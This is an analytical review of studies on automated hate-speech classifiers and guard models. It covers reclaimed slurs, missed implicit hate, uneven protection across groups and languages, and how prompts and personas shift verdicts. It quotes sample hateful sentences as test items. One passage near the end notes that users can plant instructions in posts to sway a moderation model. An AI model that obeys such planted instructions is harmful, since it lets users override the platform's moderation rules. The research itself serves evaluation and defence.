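For posts containing the n-word, the distance between Perspective's scores and the annotators' views was 0.42 when annotators imagined a Black author and 0.14 when they imagined an author who wasn't Black. Perspective gave every one of these posts a score of at least 0.40. The distances would be error rates only if the score were meant to predict how many people would report a post, and Jigsaw did not design it for that. But the difference between them is large, and the posts and scores were the same in both cases.

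Some disagreements came from missing context. Two people read a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" differently because only one of them took it as a reference to Beyoncé. Other disagreements reflected personal history. One transgender interviewee did not use the f-slur because they felt it belonged to cisgender gay men, so even "in-group" was not a simple category.

The annotators for Dorn and colleagues agreed far more often than those for Chance and colleagues, with a kappa of 0.80 for posts by in-group authors. They worked from a long list of criteria for harm, whereas Chance and colleagues gave their annotators no training and asked whether they personally would want a post reported. Dorn and colleagues also removed 88 cases in which one annotator called the post harmful and the other called it harmless. Clear criteria may produce more consistent labels, but removing the sharpest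 disagreements makes a community look more united than it is.

The 21 annotators were recruited through professional networks such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, and they don't represent their communities as a whole. Their majority view is therefore limited evidence of what those communities think. The evidence of disagreement still holds, because a broader sample would probably disagree at least as much.

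### Eight systems and three slurs

In November 2026, Chance and Chang used the same 300 posts to audit possible replacements for Perspective. They used Perspective as a baseline and paired four moderation systems with four general-purpose models: OpenAI's endpoint with GPT-4o, Llama Guard 3 with Llama 3.1, ShieldGemma with Gemma 2, and WildGuard with WildLlama. The table shows how they turned each system's output into a verdict of reclaimed or derogatory.

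| System | Output | Counted as derogatory if |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models and OpenAI's endpoint | Written label | The label was "derogatory" |
| ShieldGemma | Probability that the text breaks its hate speech policy | Above 0.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Safe or unsafe | Unsafe |
| WildGuard | Whether a user's request is harmful | Harmful |
| Perspective | Identity attack score | At or above a threshold of 0.7 |

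The entry for OpenAI is puzzling because the endpoint normally returns only flags and scores. Chance and Chang attribute the written labels to an "integrated configuration", so these results may reflect a GPT model more than the endpoint's own flags and scores. The endpoint's hate and harassment scores, which are easier to interpret, were often high for reclaimed uses, while many derogatory uses of the b-word scored near zero for hate.

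WildGuard's result was the most extreme. It flagged every reclaimed use and almost every derogatory one, so its accuracy was 37%, lower than the 41% or so it would have scored by calling every post derogatory. This shows that a platform couldn't use WildGuard to tell reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones. It doesn't show that WildGuard fails at its intended job, because AllenAI built it mainly to check requests to AI assistants, and the test used social media posts.

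Llama Guard 3's written definition of hate covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people for characteristics such as race. Chance and Chang argue that reclaimed slurs fall outside this definition, but the model flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates, almost always as hate.

The systems' agreement with the majority labels was low overall, with a kappa of 0.30 at best, but it varied by slur. All the systems did best on the b-word by most measures and worst on the n-word, where Llama 3.1 had the only positive kappa, at 0.04. Neither general-purpose nor purpose-built models were consistently better. For example, ShieldGemma outperformed Gemma 2, but GPT-4o had a slightly higher F1 than OpenAI's moderation system.

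Chance and Chang connect the poor results for the n-word to a wider pattern of AI systems serving Black users badly, though they say their data can't establish the cause. The labels are another partial explanation. The annotators agreed most about the b-word, less about the f-word and no more than chance would predict about the n-word. The systems' performance broadly followed the same pattern. If six people split four to two on a post, one changed vote produces a tie, and no classifier can agree reliably with a majority that unstable. With only 100 posts per slur, a kappa could easily be off by 0.2 in either direction, so the small negative values are hard to distinguish from zero.

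WildGuard flagged everything, and Perspective never gave a low score to a post containing the n-word. Unstable labels can't explain these results, because both systems reacted to the slur almost regardless of the rest of the text.

The audit also scored the systems against majority labels that assumed an in-group author. These labels classed about 59% of the posts as reclaimed. When the same annotators made no assumption about the author, they judged the use derogatory in 58.5% of their answers. The first figure is a share of posts and the second is a share of individual answers, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the assumption matters a great deal. The basic prompt for the general-purpose models didn't mention it, and Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had no way to take it into account. The audit would therefore penalize a system for treating an unknown author as an outsider,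 even though that choice is defensible.

### Allowing reclaimed slurs in the prompt

Chance and Chang also tried a longer prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use and told the model to assume an in-group author. It raised the F1 scores of GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's system but lowered those of Llama 3.1 and WildLlama, for which most of the changed labels were wrong. Because the prompt added the definitions and the assumption together, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

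The models' explanations changed more consistently than their verdicts. With the longer prompt, the explanations used many words from the supplied definitions. One of these words, "reclamatory", became one of the most characteristic terms in explanations for *derogatory* verdicts. Without the definitions, the explanations more often mentioned features of the post such as emoji and hashtags. A moderator reading the new explanations might think the model had applied the rule carefully, even where the verdict was wrong.

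ShieldGemma allowed a simpler test because the text of its hate speech policy is part of its prompt. The researchers added a statement that reclaimed language does not break the policy. F1, with "reclaimed" as the category to detect, rose from 0.45 to 0.64, a gain that looks impressive until one compares it with a program that calls every post reclaimed. Since 59% of the posts were reclaimed, that program would score:

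F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 1 / (0.59 + 1) ≈ 0.74

The improvement came from changes in ShieldGemma's estimated probability of a violation, which fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The added sentence had some of the intended effect, but it also made the model more lenient towards abuse. For the n-word, the two drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. For the b-word, the score fell more for derogatory uses (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02).

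A drop of 0.13 changes the verdict only for posts that originally scored between 0.50 and 0.63. Many reclaimed uses scored close enough to the threshold for the added sentence to bring them below it, and raising the threshold slightly might have had much the same effect. Chance and Chang could not test the sentence on Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard in their setup because the prompt does not change either system's output format.

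### Whether the text can settle who is speaking

Some posts identify their author's group clearly enough, but many don't. For those, the best verdict depends on who tends to post in a particular place. Using the rates from Dorn and colleagues, if a share p of the people posting these slurs are in-group, then:

share of posts that are harmful = 0.155p + 0.824(1 − p)

The result is 50% when p is about 0.48. Flagging every slur would be wrong more often than right on a forum where most users belong to the targeted group. It would usually be right on a site where few users do, but it would still silence the in-group members who post there. The calculation is rough because all the templates came from non-binary users, and outsiders would often use slurs in more openly hostile sentences.

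A platform could try to infer the author's identity from their profile or other posts. Chance and colleagues oppose such inference because it would support surveillance. Inferring identity could also introduce the prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found, since a classifier that recognises an author as Black from their dialect may judge them more harshly.

Knowing the author's identity would not settle every case. In-group members can use a slur to attack each other, and Dorn and colleagues' annotators considered such posts harmful more often when the slur was applied to someone other than the author. Even when the IYKYK annotators all imagined an in-group author, their agreement on whether to report a post was only 0.17 to 0.20.

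## Missed hate and unequal protection across groups and languages

A classifier that flags a slur even when it is used in a friendly way can also miss hostile text that contains no such words. Under a news story about a Roma family moving into a village, someone might write, "Count your spoons when they come round for tea." The comment contains no insult, threat or group name. Readers see the hostility only if they connect the family with an old stereotype about theft. Researchers call this implicit hate, meaning hate expressed through stereotype, code or irony. A classifier that has learned which words tend to appear in abuse has little to detect here, and one that receives the comment without the story can't connect it with the Roma family.

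### Abuse without the usual words

A small change to a sentence, such as an added emoji, can hide abuse from a classifier. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* tested gpt-3.5-turbo on English sentences written to check how classifiers handle emoji. The model recognised 99% of plain hateful statements, such as one calling a whole group disgusting, but only 64% of similar statements that ended with a cheerful emoji. The emoji doesn't make the statements any kinder, and arguably makes them more mocking. When an emoji replaced a violent verb instead, the model recognised 98% of the sentences.

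*Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment on German Telegram messages in which well-known antisemitic codes substantially lowered Perspective's toxicity scores.

Template tests probably understate how often classifiers miss hate. The model gpt-3.5-turbo missed 3% of HateCheck's English cases of implicit derogation, but those cases are single short sentences that name their target. The five commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues audited missed between 22% and 55% of the hateful posts in SBIC, a dataset of real posts focused on implied stereotypes. The gap is large, although the figures aren't directly comparable because the systems differ.

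Whether a classifier misses an implicitly hateful post can depend on the target, as the posts about "race mixing" and priests in Feng and colleagues' experiment suggest. But those are single examples, and comparing protection across many groups requires a large counterfactual test.

### One attack, 125 targets

Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran such a test in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, using 958,500 hostile sentences. Each combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase, and in most cases an added incitement. The phrases ranged from "don't fit in here" to claims that a group was a plague on society, and some of the incitements called for extermination. Every group appeared in the same 7,668 combinations. They also used 318,750 positive and 60,000 neutral sentences to test for false positives.

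They ran the sentences through seven systems: the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral, four prompted models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Perspective. The table shows the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, that six of the systems gave for two of the targets, "woke people" and Christians.

| System | "Woke people" | Christians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
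| Mistral's endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |

Different classifiers' scores for identical attacks on "woke people" ranged from 0.417 to 0.943, a spread of 0.526. Much of this spread has little to do with the group, although Fasching and Lelkes present it as a striking example of disagreement about a particular group. Mistral's endpoint gives high scores to almost every hostile sentence, and it averaged 0.943 both for "woke people" and across all 125 targets. Perspective averaged 0.514 across all targets, 0.429 lower than Mistral's endpoint.

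The last column is better evidence of unequal protection because it compares two targets within each system. Five of the six systems scored attacks on Christians slightly higher than attacks on "woke people", by 0.03 to 0.12. OpenAI's endpoint scored them almost twice as high. A platform that switched between OpenAI's endpoint and another of these systems could therefore change which groups it protects without changing its rules.

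Averages by category show the same pattern. Across all the systems, attacks scored 0.822 when they targeted sexual orientation, 0.786 for race and 0.769 for gender. They scored 0.557 for both ideology and education, and 0.500 for interest groups such as animal rights activists.

These averages exaggerate the differences because many of the targets were slurs. Judging by the paper's list, five of the eight labels for sexual orientation and 15 of the 20 for race were slurs, while the interest groups mostly had plain names. A sentence containing a slur would score higher even if a system treated all groups alike. Some phrases, such as "go back to where they came from", also fit certain targets better than others.

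### Thresholds that shift with the group

A lower score doesn't always mean a lower chance of a flag. Each prompted model gave a rating from 1 to 10 and a separate verdict on whether the text needed flagging. Fasching and Lelkes used logistic regression to estimate how the two were related for each group g:

P(flag | score s, group g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(s − t)))

Here t is the group's threshold, the score at which a flag becomes more likely than not, and k sets how sharply the probability of a flag changes around t. Both can differ between groups.

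Mistral Large's threshold was about 0.4 for Christians and "woke people", about 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for anti-Black slurs. It flagged attacks on Christians at lower scores than attacks on Asians, which would partly offset any difference in the scores themselves. For Claude and GPT-4o, the estimated threshold for the most severe anti-Black slur was close to zero because they flagged nearly every sentence that contained it. The exact figure is unreliable because the regression included so few unflagged sentences. Mistral Large's thresholds for slurs are also uncertain because the model often refused to rate those sentences.

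The two endpoints appeared to use fixed thresholds, about 0.40 for OpenAI and 0.63 for Mistral. The scores themselves may still treat groups unequally, as Fasching and Lelkes point out, even though a fixed threshold looks fairer. OpenAI's scores for "woke people" averaged 0.417, barely above its threshold, and varied widely, so its endpoint probably left many of those sentences unflagged.

### Kind words about Klansmen

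The classifiers disagreed more sharply on the positive sentences. Mistral's endpoint scored praise for white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it between 0.02 and 0.03. Mistral's endpoint gave praise for "alt-right members" a score of 0.957, while GPT-4o gave it 0.000.

"All KKK members are great people" has no hostile words and attacks nobody directly, but it endorses an organisation known for racist violence. The sentence would break a rule against praising violent extremists but might not break one against abusing protected groups, so OpenAI's low score is a miss only on platforms whose rules ban it.

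The systems also score slurs in friendly sentences very differently. For "All [slur] are great people" with anti-Black slurs, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, and those of OpenAI's endpoint from 0.018 to 0.142. Claude's approach catches abusive uses of slurs in friendly wording but would also penalise reclaimed uses, while OpenAI's would let both through. Neither score is clearly wrong, because a reader can't tell from the sentences who wrote them.

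### Whether lower scores are bias

Lower scores for attacks on "woke people" or graduate students may be correct. Fasching and Lelkes limit hate speech to attacks based on protected characteristics, which usually don't include political opinions or degrees. The 125 targets also included Nazis and racists, and a system that scored "All Nazis are evil" as highly as the same sentence about Jewish people would misapply this definition.

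The evidence for bias starts with groups that the definitions cover. Religion is a standard protected characteristic, yet scores for identical attacks on Christians ranged from 0.588 to 0.970. Age is protected under the definition used in the ChatGPT tests, but attacks on age groups averaged 0.599, well below the 0.696 for occupations. A classifier that followed the definition would score attacks on age groups higher than attacks on occupations, although the choice of labels may again account for some of the difference.

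Protected categories also vary by country. For *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) asked local experts to list them for six Southeast Asian countries, using national legislation as a guide. All six lists covered religion, ethnicity and gender, but only those for Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam included age, and only Thailand's included vulnerable workers. Models therefore have no single definition of hate speech to follow. Fasching and Lelkes left a definition out of their prompt because they wanted to see what each model classifies as hate speech by default.

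Much of this dispute depends on the classifier's purpose. On a platform that enforces a narrow hate speech rule, a low score for "woke people" is right, and the 0.943 from Mistral's endpoint is a false positive. But the target's legal status is irrelevant to a platform that wants to remove toxic comments, since a comment calling any group a plague on society can drive people out of a discussion. Calls to exterminate people are dangerous whoever the target is. The endpoints may have flagged such calls under separate violence categories, which the study didn't examine.

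In the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Lelkes said the inconsistencies leave some communities "far more vulnerable to online hate than others." The scores alone cannot fully support this claim for groups outside the usual definitions, because the study had no human ratings of the sentences and so measured disagreement between systems rather than errors. The researchers have since begun comparing the systems with human perceptions of hate speech.

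### PaLM 2's ratings of dehumanising text

An older case is harder to defend as a difference in definitions. *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues, 2024) examined the safety ratings that Google's PaLM 2 gave to its own hostile output. PaLM 2 rated each text as negligible, low, medium or high on six dimensions, including toxicity, violence and danger. It gave ratings of low for toxicity, medium for violence and negligible for danger to a statement that Jewish people were the root of all evil and must be exterminated. It also gave a low toxicity rating to a passage of stereotypes about Black people that ended with a claim of white superiority.

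Nearly 80% of the texts in the study were not rated dangerous. PaLM 2 blocked any text it rated high on any dimension, and the collection excludes those texts, so this percentage is not a miss rate. The individual ratings are still indefensible under any ordinary definition of toxicity.

PaLM 2's ratings were positively correlated with Perspective's scores on a sample of 12,700 texts. Google had used Perspective in training PaLM 2, and Dutta and colleagues suspect that the model's poor calibration came from Perspective, but they did not test this. Google strengthened the safeguards after the researchers reported the problem, so these ratings may not match the model's later behavior.

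### ChatGPT's false alarms outside English

The best-known test of ChatGPT found that it generally missed less hate in languages it knows less well, the opposite of what one might expect. In *Evaluating ChatGPT against Functionality Tests for Hate Speech Detection*, the published version of the emoji study, Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2024) ran gpt-3.5-turbo on HateCheck in English and on its multilingual successor in ten other languages. The table gives the percentage of cases it classified correctly in English and in the two languages where it did worst overall.

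| Type of case | Correct label | English | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 99% | 82% | 82% |
| Implicit derogation | Hateful | 97% | 89% | 99% |
| Neutral statement naming a group | Harmless | 95% | 88% | 51% |
| Hateful statement that is negated | Harmless | 91% | 41% | 34% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Harmless | 41% | 1% | 8% |

ChatGPT caught most of the hate in all three languages. It was much less accurate on harmless cases, and in Hindi it got only about half of the neutral statements about groups right. The results also overstate how often it missed slurs, because the test counted a case as wrong if the model gave no label, which happened in 11% of the Arabic slur cases and 10% of the Hindi ones. Instead of a label, ChatGPT sometimes output an explanation that it was an English language model.

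Differences between groups were also wider in Hindi. In English, macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless cases, was 91 out of 100 for cases about women and 84 for cases about Black people. In Hindi it was 71 for women, 56 for lower castes and 53 for Black people. An audit confined to English would have missed the low score for lower castes, because the English suite has no cases about caste.

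### Perspective and German

Perspective misjudged German text even though German has far more training text than most languages. Nogara and colleagues compared 2.7 million tweets from European countries and found a median toxicity score of 0.075 in German-speaking countries and 0.023 elsewhere. To check whether German speakers were just ruder, the researchers machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German versions scored higher by a median of 0.085.

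Machine translation can soften swearing, which would produce the same gap. To check, the researchers translated Italian tweets into English, and the two versions scored almost the same. They also translated Italian tweets into German, and the German versions again scored higher. Summaries of Wikipedia pages, which contain little abuse in any language, showed the same pattern.

The median difference between the German and English scores was only 0.085, but the gap was much larger for tweets with high German scores, which are the ones near a platform's threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, a platform would have removed about ten times as many tweets in German as in English translation.

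The cause was probably a technical fault rather than a learned prejudice. A handful of scores, identical to eight decimal places, accounted for more than 10% of the German results, and the researchers could not link them to particular words or to letters such as ä and ö. They collected the scores in 2022 and 2023 and could not inspect the model, so the fault remains unidentified.

### A guard model and Igbo

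Guard models missed harm in a test of misinformation, not hate. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) wrote 440 requests for articles based on false claims, such as an invented disease outbreak. They translated the requests into eight languages and filled in names from 195 countries. The table shows how often three generations of Meta's Llama Guard labelled the requests unsafe.

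| Language | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 0.7% | 10.2% | 50.3% |
| Arabic | 5.5% | 5.0% | 46.7% |
| English | 4.2% | 6.1% | 42.6% |
| Nepali | 0.2% | 4.0% | 42.2% |
| Farsi | 0.2% | 4.7% | 31.9% |
| Igbo | 1.4% | 2.4% | 9.1% |

Llama Guard 3 flagged the requests more than four times as often in English as in Igbo. Even the English rate was below half, partly because many of the requests didn't fit any of the guard's harm categories. The comparison between languages still holds because the requests were the same.

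Each new version did better in Igbo, but results in English improved so much more that the gap grew from about 3 percentage points to 33. Khan and colleagues suggest that limited training data explains the low rate. That fits Igbo, which has the least data of the eight languages, but it doesn't explain why Llama Guard 3 flagged more requests in Urdu than in English.

ChatGPT and Llama Guard thus made opposite errors in languages they handled poorly. One plausible reason is that when a model can interpret only part of a text, it may default to "hateful" if it recognises a group's name and a hostile word, and to "safe" if it recognises very little. Neither study tested this explanation.

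### Newer tests in Southeast Asian and African languages

Some of the most detailed recent evidence on hate speech itself comes from Ng and colleagues, who worked with native speakers to adapt HateCheck to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. They kept 13,579 cases on which three annotators agreed unanimously. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for six of the twelve models they tested.

| Model | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
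|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 89.0 | 82.6 | 80.2 | 87.6 |
| Gemini (Google) | 84.6 | 78.5 | 76.5 | 79.8 |
| Gemma (Google, open) | 80.4 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek | 74.5 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 77.3 |
| Llama 8B (Meta, open) | 65.1 | 59.5 | 69.1 | 72.4 |
| Pangea (open) | 68.3 | 53.8 | 57.1 | 73.9 |

Scores depended more on the model than on the language. In Tagalog, o3 scored 29 points higher than Pangea, while o3's scores varied by only 9 points across the four languages. The weaker models are also the cheap, open ones that a small platform is most likely to run itself.

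Pangea's multilingual pretraining left out Tagalog, which likely explains its result in that language. After Ng and colleagues trained Pangea on labelled Tagalog tweets, its score rose by 14 points.

Most of the models caught open threats and slurs in every language. They did worst on counter-speech, as ChatGPT had. Their results on implicit derogation were uneven, especially where the meaning depended on local idioms, and cases that relied on slang were also hard. Requiring unanimous agreement probably removed many of the subtlest cases, so implicit hate in real posts is likely to be even harder to detect.

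African languages have had less attention, and models perform worse in them than in English where researchers have compared the two. *AfriGuard* (2026) trained a small guard model on examples in English and ten African languages, and it still performed better in English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes AfriHate, a collection of hate speech and abuse in fifteen African languages, labelled by native speakers who knew the local culture. Models' performance on it depended heavily on the language.

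Few of these tests cover text that mixes languages within a sentence or spells one language in another's script, although many multilingual people write this way. Datasets built for individual languages miss such text. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists mixed-language text among the areas where detection is least mature. Ng and colleagues left it for future work, although they note that people in the region often mix languages to evade moderation.

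### Real tweets in eight languages

All the test suites contain far more hate than a real feed does. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, avoided this by sampling 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Trained native speakers labeled the tweets. The main samples covered Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. On average, 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

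At that rate, even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. If it caught 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged just 1% of the others, the share of its flags that were correct would be:

precision = (0.9 × 0.0029) / (0.9 × 0.0029 + 0.01 × 0.9971) ≈ 0.21

GPT-5.1, prompted without examples, caught a large share of the hate but with very low precision. Perspective did not achieve both high precision and high recall at any threshold. Both performed particularly poorly in the non-European languages. Of the eight languages, English ranked behind several other European ones, despite its larger resources.

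Perspective and the other conventional classifiers were more useful for ranking. About half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores, so human moderators could start there. Tonneau and colleagues simulated such a system, with moderators reviewing tweets with both high hate scores and high engagement. In the simulation, about 1,000 moderators prevented most engagement with hate in German. A similar result in Arabic required at least ten times as many, partly because detection was worse and partly because tweet volume differed.

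With the number of moderators the platform had reported for each language, the simulation achieved meaningful reductions in English, French and German, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated". Spanish and Portuguese are widely spoken, so better classifiers alone would not have closed that gap. The platform would also have had to hire more moderators who could read those languages.

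## How instructions, personas and stated confidence change the verdict

A prompted model's verdict depends on the instruction as well as the comment, so the same model can flag a comment for one platform and allow it for another. This is useful when the platforms have different rules. But the verdict can also change with the phrasing of the question, or with a persona, an identity the prompt gives the model to adopt before it judges the text. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore introduce a bias without changing the rules.

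### One question in five forms

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Go To Extremes*, tested how much the form of the question matters for implicit hate. They asked three models, LLaMA-2-7b, Mixtral-8x7b and GPT-3.5-Turbo, whether posts without profanity were hateful. Each of the five versions of the question came with six worked examples. Half of the 1,200 posts they used from SBIC were hateful, so the precision and recall they report imply roughly these error rates:

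| Form of the question | Mixtral: harmless flagged | Mixtral: hateful missed | GPT-3.5: harmless flagged | GPT-3.5: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | 70% | 2% | 8% | 23% |
| Choose "A: Yes" or "B: No" | 100% | 0% | 13% | 16% |
| Fill a gap with "hateful" or "neutral" | 76% | 2% | 8% | 20% |
| Answer yes or no, then explain | 23% | 14% | 10% | 21% |
| Answer yes or no, then name the target | 21% | 17% | 7% | 25% |

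When Mixtral had to choose between A and B, it flagged every post. With the same form of question on ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about groups, it flagged no harmless statements and missed 84% of the hateful ones. A simple preference for option A can't explain both results.

Mixtral produced about two thirds fewer false positives when the prompt asked for an explanation than when it asked a plain yes-or-no question. Mixtral wrote its verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation can't have improved the verdict. The two prompts also used different worked examples, which may account for the drop.

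GPT-3.5 was much steadier in this test, although in Li and colleagues' study a stricter prompt made it flag far fewer harmless comments. All three models date from 2023 or earlier, and current models may vary less than Mixtral did.

Some newer open models are still sensitive to the instruction. Ye, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Profanity as a cue*, added a swear word to the end of harmless HateCheck sentences and asked models such as Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 whether the result was hate speech. Accuracy fell sharply. Telling the models to reason before answering made the drop smaller in the larger models but often made it bigger in the smaller ones. It also made the models more likely to flag harmless sentences that already contained profanity. The prompt may be part of the reason, because its first step was to check for profanity.

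The same sensitivity affects written policies. A platform can change its rules by editing a policy prompt, without training a new model, but *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that small changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter decisions about identical content. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) raises the same concern about structure and formatting. Rewriting one rule may therefore also change verdicts unrelated to that rule.

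Instructions can also come from sources other than the platform. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) points out that general-purpose models process instructions in layers, and a platform's moderation rules may conflict with a layer that takes priority. A user can also try to influence the verdict by putting instructions to the model in a post, a technique called prompt injection.

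### Judging as a member of a group

Researchers sometimes use personas to imitate the variety of views among human annotators. Das, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how much the persona matters in *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection*. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o the persona of an annotator from a particular group, then repeated the task with a persona from outside that group. One prompt began, "You are an annotator with gender FEMALE." The models labelled 3,003 tweets, found by searching for slurs and insults, and 998 comments from the ETHOS dataset. The table shows how often the two personas in each pair gave different labels.

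| Personas compared | GPT-3.5, tweets | GPT-4o, tweets | GPT-3.5, ETHOS | GPT-4o, ETHOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim / not Muslim | 8.0% | 8.5% | 6.3% | 3.4% |
| Asian / not Asian | 8.2% | 4.5% | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| Black / not Black | 6.9% | 6.2% | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| Female / not female | 5.9% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Mental disability / no disability | 6.1% | 4.1% | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Physical disability / no disability | 4.2% | 5.9% | 3.6% | 2.8% |

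The highest figure, 8.5%, is about 256 tweets that received a different label. Some of those differences may be random, since the researchers don't report how often labels changed when they used the same persona twice. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* that personas have a real effect. They gave four open models different personality types, and the hate speech labels shifted even with the models set to avoid random variation.

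The direction of the effect is harder to interpret. In GPT-3.5, the Muslim persona was generally more permissive than the non-Muslim persona, but in GPT-4o it was more sensitive to comments about religion and ethnicity. For example, only the Muslim persona flagged "Syria has a religion problem". The paper attributes such differences to the annotators' backgrounds and experiences, but a persona has neither, so a reversal between two versions of ChatGPT is better evidence about the models than about Muslims.

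Das, Zhang and colleagues suggest that choosing the right persona could reduce bias. The mental disability persona had the highest accuracy on the tweets, many of which contained insults about mental disability. But with GPT-4o its accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 76.0% for the persona without a disability, a difference of about six tweets. All these scores are also less impressive given that human annotators had called 69% of the tweets hateful, so a program that flagged every tweet would have been 69% accurate.

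A persona is a poor substitute for asking people from the group it represents. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) tested three models and found that personas improved hate speech classification, but the models' answers didn't match those of the real groups. The models' explanations also got worse with personas, and they flagged too much content with or without one.

### Left and right personas

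Giving a model a political persona can change which side it favors when flagging toxic content. Feng and colleagues produced partisan differences by changing the pretraining text, but a persona requires only a sentence or two in the prompt.

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues started with 200,000 machine-written descriptions of people. They gave each description to a model as a persona and had it answer the Political Compass Test, a 62-question survey that places people on economic left-right and social authoritarian-libertarian scales. For each of six models, they then selected 400 personas that had produced extreme answers. Three models judged text, and the other three judged memes.

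On 10,000 text examples covering ten target groups, the personas barely changed average accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B scored 80.8% without a persona and 81.3% with one. But the kinds of errors varied with the persona's politics. Llama-3.1-70B caught 83.5% of the hateful examples with libertarian-left personas and 73.8% with authoritarian-right ones. With the libertarian-left personas, it also flagged more examples overall (36.7% against 31.5%), and a slightly smaller share of its flags were correct.

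The researchers then used 688 Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled as hateful towards political groups. The table shows the percentage of posts each model detected with left and right personas, for four of the seven targets.

| Target | Llama 8B: left | Llama 8B: right | Qwen 32B: left | Qwen 32B: right | Llama 70B: left | Llama 70B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66.4 | 47.9 | 54.0 | 37.3 | 69.6 | 51.0 |
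| Left-wingers | 60.5 | 42.0 | 48.4 | 35.1 | 61.2 | 41.4 |
| Right-wingers | 56.6 | 42.5 | 44.1 | 50.4 | 63.1 | 75.9 |
| Republicans | 51.2 | 40.6 | 45.1 | 51.4 | 55.5 | 68.0 |

In the small Llama model, left-wing personas detected more hate against everyone. In the two larger models, one Llama and one Qwen, personas on each side were more sensitive to attacks on their own side. Model size is a plausible explanation for the difference, since the two Llama models belong to the same family, but three models are too few to establish a general trend.

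Most personas would probably have a smaller effect, because the researchers chose the ones that moved the models' political answers furthest. They also compared left personas only with right ones, so the results don't show whether a right persona made the model more likely than usual to flag attacks on Republicans or a left persona made it less likely. And since every post was labeled hateful, the test can't detect whether a persona also makes the model flag harmless criticism of the persona's own side.

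Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found a smaller effect in eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. They varied the political persona along with the wording, answer format and other features of the prompt, and measured the average probability of hate each model assigned across a test set. Personas accounted for a standard deviation of at most 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The wording of the instruction accounted for 0.06 to 0.10 in all but the smallest Gemma model, where it reached 0.22. The researchers consider the persona effect small compared with the differences between target groups. On average, the models' AUC was 0.69 for hate against LGBTQ+ people and 0.57 for hate against women.

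Those two measures use different units, so they can't show exactly how much more the target matters. Averaging over all the targets would also hide the pattern Civelli and colleagues found. If a persona raised the scores for attacks on one group and lowered them equally for attacks on another, the average wouldn't change. None of the ten groups in the test was a political party or movement. The two studies are therefore compatible, with personas having a small effect on most hate speech verdicts and a larger one when the target is political.

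### Safety training and political personas

Safety training might make a model's verdicts harder to shift with a persona. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared "censored" models, which have had substantial safety training, with "uncensored" ones, which have had little, by giving both kinds political personas and having them detect explicit and implicit hate. People sometimes present uncensored models as more objective because they have fewer built-in restrictions.

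The censored models were more accurate than the uncensored ones, at 69.0% compared with 64.1% on the study's strict measure, and a persona's ideology swayed them less. Their accuracy advantage is about 5 points in the published version, but the 2025 preprint put the censored models' accuracy at 78.7%, which would make the advantage about 15 points.

Neither kind of model handled irony well, and accuracy varied widely with the group under attack. All the models were also overconfident, so their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. The result is good evidence against assuming that an uncensored model will be a fairer judge, but it doesn't show that the censored models are fair. A model that resists personas might also resist a legitimate instruction to correct its errors about a particular group.

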